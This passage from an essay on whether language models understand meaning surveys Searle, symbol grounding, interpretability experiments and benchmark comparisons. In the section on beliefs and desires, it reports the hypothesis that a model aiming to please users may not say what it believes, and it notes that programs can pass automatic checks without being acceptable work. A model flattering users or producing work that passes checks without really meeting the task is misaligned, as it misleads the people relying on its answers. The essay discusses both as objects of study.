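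Searle fairly replied that a gap in his argument doesn't show that the room contains a second mind. The only reason to suppose that it does is that the answers are good, and he was questioning whether good answers are enough. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program were enough, his stomach would understand things too. This is less persuasive, since a stomach can't answer questions about a burned hamburger, though Searle would say that only the people outside the room see the symbols as answers. The exchange supports neither premise 4 nor the claim that the room understands.

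Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that people find the Chinese room argument convincing largely because they imagine someone leafing through a fixed rulebook, in which "mountain" and "river" are unrelated marks. That was a reasonable picture of AI in 1980, but training gives related words related codes inside a network. The picture also understates the scale. If a network with a trillion weights uses each of them once to produce a token, a man doing one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years per token. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a process could amount to.

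Searle could reply that the man is still only doing arithmetic, however long it takes. Kim accepts that the argument's form may still work, but objects that premises which seemed obvious for a rulebook now need a separate defence. Kim doesn't claim that modern systems understand.

### The robot reply

Another group of critics, at Yale, agreed that the man could never learn what "hamburger" means, but blamed his isolation from the world. They said a computer would genuinely understand if it were inside a robot with a camera to see with and arms to hammer nails. Searle noticed that they had given up strong AI by adding a causal connection with the world to the program. He also denied that this connection would produce understanding. If the man were inside the robot's head, some of the incoming symbols would come from the camera and some of the outgoing ones would move the arms, but he wouldn't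 know this, and the camera would only give him more squiggles to look up.

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, answered that a man with a rulebook is the wrong kind of link between symbols and things, but that this doesn't show every kind is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Tim Crane thought that if the man began acting among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That is surely true of a man, who already knows what hamburgers are and only has to match them to a new word, but a computer would have nothing to match the word to.

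Ray Kurzweil applied Searle's reasoning to the brain, which works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that have no meaning in themselves. When Marta looks at her kettle, only a pattern of nerve signals reaches her brain, and a tiny man sorting those signals by shape would understand as little as Searle does in his room. So Searle's answer to the robot reply would, if it worked, seem to prove that people don't understand either. Searle avoided this conclusion by holding that brains have special causal powers that no program has merely by being run. He said little about what these powers are and left that question to science.

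### Symbol grounding and the octopus

Ten years after Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a narrower question, about how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone would find that every definition leads only to more words. The same would happen to someone who knew no English and looked up "kettle" in an English dictionary. "Kettle" leads to "a vessel for boiling water", "vessel" to "a container for liquids", and "container" to "an object that holds things, such as a kettle", but nothing connects these words to an actual kettle. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that, on Harnad's view, such symbols are parasitic on meanings in our heads, just as the words in a book mean something only to people who read it.

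*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to this problem. The senses first produce copies of what they take in, which he called iconic representations. The system then reduces these to the features that distinguish one category from another, producing categorical representations, and attaches names to them. Once it has some basic names, it can combine them to form others. A child who knows pots, spouts and boiling water by sight can learn "kettle" from a description. Only some words need direct contact with the world, but a system trained on text alone seems to start without any such contact.

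Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, as *Agentic Large Language Models* retells it, two castaways on different islands write to each other over a cable on the seabed. A very clever octopus listens in until it has learned which messages tend to follow which, and then starts answering in place of one of them. It does well at small talk, and can answer "lovely" when the other islander writes that she has put the kettle on. But when she asks for help defending herself against a bear, the deception fails because the octopus has never had access to the things the words refer to.

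Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on words will fail when the conversation turns to a situation absent from its data. They also hold, as a matter of principle, that such a system can't learn meaning however large it becomes. The prediction is hard to test by asking current models about bears. They can give sensible advice, but they have trained on a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. A fairer test would use something nobody has written about, such as the invented custom that turned Marta's "I love it" into a promise of more green paint. Repeated success with such cases would count against the prediction, but not against the claim that a system trained only on words can't learn meaning.

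In 2021, Bender and other colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that join pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the program usually picks each token partly at random, using the network's probabilities. The phrase describes this last step accurately but leaves out how the network arrives at the probabilities, which is where any understanding would have to be. A woman who tosses a coin to choose between two apt replies can understand both. The claim that no meaning is involved therefore needs a separate argument, such as the octopus thought experiment.

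### Meaning as a word's place among other words

These critics assume that a word has meaning for a speaker only if she has some connection of her own to what it stands for. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected this assumption in 2022. They hold a conceptual-role view, in which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice or a prime number, and people understand these concepts through what they imply and exclude. Text is full of such relations, so a network could learn them from it.

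Linguists have long held that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains how networks use this. The network stores each word as a list of numbers, which are its coordinates in a space with many dimensions. Training moves words with similar uses close together, so "kettle" should end up nearer to "teapot" than to "carburettor". Attention then adjusts these numbers to the context, so the network can represent "kettle" differently in "a different kettle of fish" than in a sentence about tea.

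On this account, a text-trained model has most of what it takes to mean something by "kettle". It can infer that a kettle that has just boiled will burn your hand, or that one with a hole in the bottom is no use for making tea. But it can't pick out a kettle on a shelf or tell by the weight whether it is full. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a person blind from birth knows what the word means without ever having seen a kettle. They would be right that sight isn't necessary, but a blind person has usually held a kettle.

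A deeper difficulty is that relations between words may not be enough to determine what the words are about. Left and right, for example, are mirror images. A model can learn from text that left is the opposite of right and that most people write with the right hand, but it seems that something outside the text has to determine which side is which.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a simple grid described in text. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the model could then use direction words that weren't in the examples. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled the directions, which destroyed the relations between them. This suggests that the model already had a pattern of how the directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to apply it to the grid.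 Other researchers found that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that matches how people perceive colours.

Both results fit Harnad's idea that a few grounded words can support many others. But the grid was made of text, so the experiment didn't connect any word to a real direction.

### Reference through other people

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit reference from the community whose writing they are trained on, much as people inherit it from the community they belong to. People can talk about the nineteenth-century mathematician Peano without having met him, and about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because their community's history of using these names links the names to the man and the galaxy. On this view, when a model writes "kettle", the word refers to kettles because the people it learned from were referring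 to them.

This answers part of the octopus argument, since a speaker doesn't need her own contact with a thing to refer to it. But it isn't obvious that a language model belongs to the community in the required way. A parrot that squawks "Andromeda" hasn't referred to a galaxy, and one might think a speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do. Kim reports that the philosopher Emma Borg thinks the outputs of language models have real meaning because they belong to an existing practice. Borg distinguishes this from original intentionality, a mind's ability to have thoughts about things on its own account.

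Even if models do inherit reference, it doesn't amount to much understanding. A driver who hears from a mechanic that her carburettor has failed can ask what a new one costs, and so refer to carburettors, without knowing what they do. A model that inherits reference to carburettors is in the same position, and anything else it knows about them has to come from another source.

### Meaning as use

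Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that, in most cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On this view, knowing what "kettle" means is being able to use the word as other speakers do, and many of those uses have little to do with boiling water. Suppose Ivan asks Marta what she really thinks of the green, and she says she'll put the kettle on. Anyone who knows how people use this phrase will notice that she hasn't answered him. A model that explains this has grasped something about the phrase that it couldn't have learned from a dictionary.

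If meaning is use, how much a text-trained model grasps depends on what counts as use. If conversation is enough, the model takes part in it. But people also use the word "kettle" while filling one, handing it over or shouting a warning, and the model knows these activities only from descriptions. The philosopher Peter Winch, who followed Wittgenstein, wrote in 1958 that understanding Chinese is not a matter of knowing how probable its various words are. He thought using a language meant taking part in the life that goes with it, so someone who shares his view could accept that meaning is use and still doubt that a language model understands.

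The use account gives behaviour more weight than the other accounts do, including behaviour that counts against the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then failed to apply it in ways that no person who could give the definition would. The researchers called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. On the use account, failing to apply the concept is itself a failure to understand it, and a model that always applied it correctly would fully understand that concept, whereas Searle would say that such a model might still understand nothing.

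### What images, tools and action change

Many current models also train on images. One common method teaches the network to tell matching pairs of pictures and captions from mismatched ones. This brings the network's code for a photograph of a kettle close to its code for "a kettle on a stove". Such a model can find the kettle in a new photograph, which a text-only model can't do.

Whether this solves the grounding problem is less clear. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the tie between a representation and the thing it is about. In their view, this tie depends on the representation having the right causal history with the world, and neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it. They think that some text-only models acquire such a history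 when people rate their answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, when a rater marks down the advice to put a plastic electric kettle on a gas flame, a fact about kettles influences the model's weights.

Schüle disagrees. He thinks this stage of training changes the model's output without much changing how it represents words, and points out that earlier GPT models handled meaning in similar ways before developers added this stage. Both views could be right if reference depends on history, because a system's history can change while its representations stay almost the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that grounding may be an important step towards understanding, not that grounded models understand anything.

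Training on images has also helped less in practice than one might expect. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2023 study in which models trained on pictures and text struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and a 2026 study that found many of the known problems remained. A model could recognise Marta's kettle and still be wrong about which side of the sink it is on.

Acting gives a model a different kind of contact with the world. Developers now connect language models to tools, so a model can run the code it has written, or delete a file and then fail to open it. A model controlling an internet-connected kettle could switch it on, read the temperature and detect that the kettle was empty. Such results correct the model's use of "full" and "boil" in a way that was never available to the octopus.

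However, the correction usually reaches the model as more text, and it changes the weights only if developers later train on the record. Nothing happens to the model if the kettle boils dry, either. According to the book, no known study tests whether acting this way changes how a model represents words.

### Arguments that no behaviour could answer

Searle's critics also combined their replies by imagining a robot whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain and whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Searle agreed that people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind if they knew nothing more about it. He thought they would stop once they learned that it ran a formal program. Harnad, who had asked for sensory contact with the world, argued in 2012 that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feelings, such as the feeling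 of understanding. Bender and Koller's principle likewise applies to a text-trained system of any size. Building a better-behaved machine could not refute these positions, because they all imply that a machine could behave as if it understood without understanding, as Block argued with his lookup-table machine.

This doesn't make the positions wrong, because they are claims about what understanding is, and such claims depend more on arguments than on test results. When critics asked Searle how he knew that other people understood Chinese, he replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. His example gives some reason to doubt that understanding simply consists of good answers. But his conclusion depends on premise 4, and he never gave a good reason to believe it.

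Because evidence can't count against these arguments, they are also of limited use to anyone who uses a model. Searle stipulated that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, so even if Searle is right, his argument gives Marta no reason to expect bad advice about her kettle. The octopus argument does give her a reason for caution, because it includes a prediction about what a system will do in unfamiliar situations. That prediction also means that evidence can count against the argument.

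Pavlick argues that researchers should also treat grounding as an empirical question, by examining whether a model's internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. That would require looking inside the system, which neither the islander nor the people outside Searle's room could do.

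## What would have to be going on inside the model

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it processes Marta's story, change some of those numbers, and run the story again. Neuroscientists can't do anything this exact with Ivan's brain. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses these records and changes to work out how a model produces its answers.

Its results matter most to people who think understanding depends on how behaviour comes about, as Block's lookup-table machine suggests. On this view, a good explanation of why Marta chose a Thursday isn't enough to show understanding, because a model could produce the same words in different ways. It understands if it kept track of who knows what about the kitchen, but perhaps not if it only matched the story to a common plot.

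### Reading a representation, then changing it

Othello is a board game played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show which colour is now on each square.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it reliably continued games with legal moves. The researchers had left out every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and the model could still continue those games legally.

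To find out whether the model was keeping track of the board, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small separate program that takes a network's activations, meaning the numbers the network computes for a particular text, and learns to guess some fact from them. The simplest kind computes

w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the number b from labelled examples. A result above zero means yes. Simple probes did badly at recovering the board, but more complicated ones had an error rate of only 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got near-perfect results from simple probes too. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, where Li's team had asked whether it was black or white.

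A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that Othello-GPT's activations might record only the moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from them. Or the activations might contain the board as a by-product that has no effect on which move the model chooses.

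So both teams also overwrote the part of the activations that represented a particular disc, flipping its colour or erasing it. The model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is hard to explain unless the model was using a representation of the board to choose its moves.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to mean seeing how things are connected, and ask what a network would need inside it to do that. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the network connects. In conceptual understanding, it connects the many appearances of one thing. In factual understanding, which they call "state-of-the-world understanding", it connects different things as they are connected in the world. In principled understanding, it connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

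Their example of conceptual understanding comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have units, so a single unit usually takes part in many of them. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to re-express the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few features out of millions. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in photographs, and in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". It activated most strongly only for that bridge, which suggests that it represented the Golden Gate Bridge specifically rather than bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model says.

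Othello-GPT is their main evidence for factual understanding of a situation that changes. A version trained on expert games also seemed to take the whole position into account, because its choice of move depended on distant squares that didn't affect whether the move was legal. A version trained on random games relied mostly on the squares that determined legality. But Nanda's team found that the model relied less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game. They suspected that simpler shortcuts work well enough once few empty squares are left. So a model can have an accurate representation of a situation and not always use it.

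### How a small network came to add on a circle

For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz cite another experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer network on sums modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The researchers gave the network some sums with their answers, kept others back to test it, and never gave it the rule.

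At first the network memorised the training sums, so it soon got all of them right but did badly on the rest, much as LOOK-UP failed on times missing from its table. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the unseen ones jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

The jump occurred only when the training included a second penalty, called weight decay, which grows with the square of each weight. The network could reduce this penalty by replacing a large store of memorised answers with a compact procedure that gave the same results. Nanda's team worked out what the procedure was:

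1. Turn each number into an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle. So 55 becomes about 175° and 71 about 226°.
2. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.
3. Combine the two angles A and B using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This takes only multiplication and addition. The total is about 401°, which is the same position as 41°, so the circle takes care of starting again after 112.
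4. For each possible answer from 0 to 112, turn back by that answer's angle and take the cosine of what remains. The correct answer, 13, leads exactly back to the start and scores 1, the highest possible score.

The weakness of this method is that nearby answers score almost as well. On the circle just described, 14 scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles at once, with each number turning k times as far on circle k, and adds up the scores for each possible answer c:

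score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

If k is 30, for example, the score for 14 drops to −0.10. On this circle 28 scores 0.99, but it scored only 0.67 on the first. Different wrong answers score close to 1 on different circles, and only 13 scores 1 on all five circles the network used.

To see when this procedure had developed, the researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training. This let them measure how well the network did using only memory, with the procedure disabled, and using only the procedure, with everything else disabled. The procedure had formed before the score on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%, which happened while weight decay was clearing away the memorised answers. For a while, anyone who looked only at the scores would have underestimated what the network had learned.

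Beckmann and Queloz seem too generous when they say that the network's procedure for modular addition meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. Their reason is that it brings many facts under one principle and extends to new cases. But EQUATION also contains a compact principle about falling objects, and few people would say that a one-line formula understands gravity. The network also covers only a narrow range of questions about how things might have been different, since nobody can ask it what the answer would be on a 12-hour clock or why the numbers start again. Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this point. They call such understanding "crystallised", because it is fixed once training ends, and distinguish it from a "fluid" ability to find new principles for new kinds of problem.

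The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained to predict tokens can only store and recombine its examples, because this network stored its examples at first and later learned a rule.

### Several procedures for one task

Large models are messier and can combine several mechanisms to produce one answer. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one set of mechanisms estimates that the total is about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together they produce 95. Recalling that Michael Jordan played basketball also involves at least two routes. Words such as "plays" and "sport" make sports in general, including football, more likely answers, while the name strengthens basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

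Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare the model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. Some mechanisms implement principles, others are rough shortcuts, and others store text word for word. Researchers can partly separate these mechanisms. When Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, the model became much worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its logical reasoning.

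Using several procedures for one task isn't in itself a sign of poor understanding. A person who understands addition may add 36 and 59 by noticing that the total must be a little under 100 and must end in 5. Having several procedures becomes a problem when they disagree. Researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together do one job) that correctly followed the logical form of simple arguments. But when a valid argument had implausible premises, other mechanisms that responded to its content could outweigh the circuit, and the model became less likely to accept the argument.

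People make this mistake too, and psychologists call it belief bias. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people have a distinctive ability to override their shortcuts, and that people look for fewer, more general principles, while language models show only early signs of anything similar. If they are right, parallel mechanisms count against human-like understanding. They count against there being any understanding at all only where a poor procedure overrides a good one, and how often that happens will vary by subject.

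The same thing could happen with the version of Marta's story in which praising a gift commits the giver to repeating it. A model might have a procedure that tracks this invented custom and still answer only that she lied to spare Ivan's feelings, because the familiar pattern is stronger. That answer wouldn't prove that the model had missed the custom. Nor could we tell from a right answer to the original story which procedure had produced it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success leaves open whether a model relies on general principles or on many shortcuts.

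### What a model has ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that language models have something like a shared workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) borrows the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of them can access.

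They looked for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change in the activations at one layer changes the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its words:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Here h stands for the activations. The average covers a thousand texts and includes effects on words much later in each text. Averaging picks out what tends to make the model say "spider" in general, rather than what happened to do so in one sentence.

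Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions that required an unspoken step like this, randomly chosen swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

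Swapping the unspoken step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked because the pattern for "ant" already contains some of the pattern for "6".

Another experiment tested two uses of the same information. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers suppressed the most active workspace patterns across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions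 about as well as before.

These results matter for judging understanding because the experiments changed a fact inside the network and checked whether the conclusions that depend on it changed too. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model doesn't handle small numbers through the workspace, or the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

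In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that match a single token, such as "spider". It would miss "wanting to spare her brother's feelings" and much else that matters in Marta's story. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. They don't claim to have found the whole architecture of the brain's workspace in the model. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while the sharing they found happens in a single pass through the network.

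They also take no position on whether the model experiences anything. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI site Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an openly available model, says the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, questioned the company's researchers while the paper was still in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

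### Representing the world and acting on it

To decide whether a model has a mind, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether it has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They think beliefs and desires require both. A map of Marta's town, for example, represents its streets but has no beliefs about them and no desire to go anywhere.

They take a condition for representation from each of several rival philosophical theories and argue that language models meet them all. The models' internal states carry information about the world and affect what the models do. These states support recognisable reasoning, and their structure mirrors that of what they represent. They also came about through training, which selects for success. Meeting one theory's condition would persuade only people who hold that theory, so meeting all of them makes a stronger case.

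The evidence on dispositions is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder. That looks like planning with the other player in mind. But a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. If a model condemns Marta's lie under one phrasing and defends it under another, it is hard to say what the model believes about the lie.

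Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, whose beliefs and desires last only until it ends. Such an agent would be strange, but it could still understand Marta's story while discussing it. Or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the changing answers, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent support, because otherwise any inconsistency could be explained away as a lie. That support might come from inside the network, for example from evidence that the model represents the same judgment of Marta under both phrasings. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive.

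The distinction also applies to understanding. Someone who understands a situation can use that understanding when a new case requires it. A representation that affects a model's behaviour only under certain phrasings gives the model that ability only some of the time.

### Attributing a mind all at once

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this piecemeal approach starts in the wrong place. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", as *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them. Their argument has three steps:

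1. Simple observation shows that ChatGPT does things such as understanding and answering our questions.
2. Such abilities come in a network with others. A system that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. So ChatGPT has the whole set.

They say the argument doesn't depend on functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the roles they play. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability can't help us discover a model's mental states, so a defender of their view doesn't need to wait for results about circuits.

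They devote much of their case to answering sceptics. They object to the inference from "it is autocomplete" to "it is just autocomplete", which resembles the redescription fallacy. They also reject what they call the performance–existence fallacy, the belief that poor performance is evidence that a mind is absent. Aliens with perfect memories would commit this fallacy if they concluded that humans have no minds because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago. The weakness is real, but it doesn't show that we lack minds. Their warning is fair when applied to odd mistakes, including those that parallel mechanisms produce.

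The argument's first step is the most open to doubt. Saying that a language model understood the question goes further than observing that it gave the right answer, and the two sides disagree about whether we may go that far. In Maudlin's shop with the fake fruit, a customer who insists that she can simply see an apple is ignoring what she knows about the shop.

The second step can also work against them. If understanding always comes with beliefs and desires, then evidence that a model's beliefs and desires are too unstable to count would also be evidence that it doesn't understand. It seems more likely that a model can have some of these without the others. Othello-GPT, for example, keeps track of a board, but nobody has shown that it wants to win.

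### Small cases and missing standards

The clearest findings come from the simplest systems. Othello has 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit flies that biologists study. The network that adds on a circle did only addition. It is much harder to check how a model represents kitchens or brothers, because researchers can't label every fact about them and train a probe for each.

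Work on large models avoids some of these problems but has others. Researchers usually choose tasks where they already know what the intermediate step should be, such as the spider, so their success rates don't show how often models reason this way in ordinary use. Beckmann and Queloz also note a dispute over whether the second networks used to extract features find the ones the model uses, since some may be statistical artefacts. Even a proven circuit shows only that a model can do something in a certain way. Some researchers therefore test from the outside whether a model's answers fit a single coherent picture of the world.

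Even with better tools, there would still be no agreed theory of what internal structure is enough for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding means grasping connections, and their evidence is relevant to anyone who shares that assumption. Searle would see every circuit they describe as more symbol processing, and someone who thinks understanding requires experience would say their evidence doesn't address the question.

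Even people who accept the assumption have no threshold for how often a system must use the right structure before it counts as understanding a subject, because current theories of understanding don't provide one. Othello-GPT, for example, uses its internal representation of the board for most of a game but less towards the end, and a larger model may use a sound procedure on most arguments but not on implausible ones.

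## What "human-level" adds to "understanding"

Suppose Marta's decorator and a language model each take a test of 100 questions about paint, and each gets 80 right. When they retake the test a week later, the decorator gets the same 80 right, because those are the things he knows. The model also scores 80, but it misses a different 20. If it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly at each sitting, it will get only about 11 of the 100 right in all of ten sittings (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

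Suppose the developers fix this, so that the model gets the same 80 questions right every week. It may still get different questions wrong than the decorator does. He misses the ones about resin chemistry, while the model answers those correctly but wrongly says that Marta can paint over damp plaster.

"Human-level" could mean that a system scores as highly as people do, is as reliable as they are, or succeeds and fails in the same places. The argument that behaviour establishes human-level understanding goes from "as good as people's" to "human-level" without specifying which of these is meant. Anyone making the argument also needs to specify which people they mean, since a professional decorator sets a different standard from a typical adult.

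### Matching people's scores

Even a simple comparison of scores depends on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The difference was mostly memory. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard set-up. OpenAI's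 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

News reports, including TNW's by its own admission, then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard set-up. Part of the apparent gap between the two models therefore came from the difference in conditions.

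The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because the people who tried these games remembered what they had been thinking a move ago. Someone playing under the Standard conditions would be more like a person with amnesia who has to rely on her notes. ARC Prize keeps the Standard set-up because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way.

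ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles, and reports that humans can solve every game. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level, so it excludes players who gave up. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra reached human level on these games, in both score and efficiency, once it had a working memory. Its lower score in the Standard set-up is poor evidence that it failed to understand the games. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Astra passed 28.7% of the tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use in which several agents come into conflict. We would need to know how people do on the same tasks to tell whether that is below human level.

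### Matching people's reliability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable at it. It has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them so that it knows how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A curve of this kind has the form

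P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is two days' work for a professional, but a professional who failed at half of her two-day jobs would lose most of her clients. If, for illustration, h is 16 hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very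 short.

A model can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. The consistent results resemble those of the decorator, who always knows the same things, and the varied ones resemble those of the model that misses a different 20 questions each week. A user who could tell which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes could rely on it for those.

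These figures don't show that models are less reliable than people. For most tasks, METR uses only the times of people's successful attempts, so the horizon leaves out how often people fail. Skilled people also fail at two-day jobs in unfamiliar code. Comparing reliability would require failure rates for models and people on the same tasks.

The comparison would still cover only one kind of work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It also found that models do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when an automatic check decides. A program that no colleague would accept can still pass every automatic check.

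### Why exams work for people

An exam contains only a few of the questions an examiner could ask. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams still work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

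They state this exactly. An interpretation f of a concept sorts definitions and examples into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a minimal set for which

f ∈ F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f*

Anyone who would misunderstand a concept only in the ways humans do, and who answers every question in S correctly, understands it. But a language model's interpretation may lie outside F. The model could then answer all of those questions correctly and still be wrong about much else, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a potemkin.

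To look for potemkins, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they then asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

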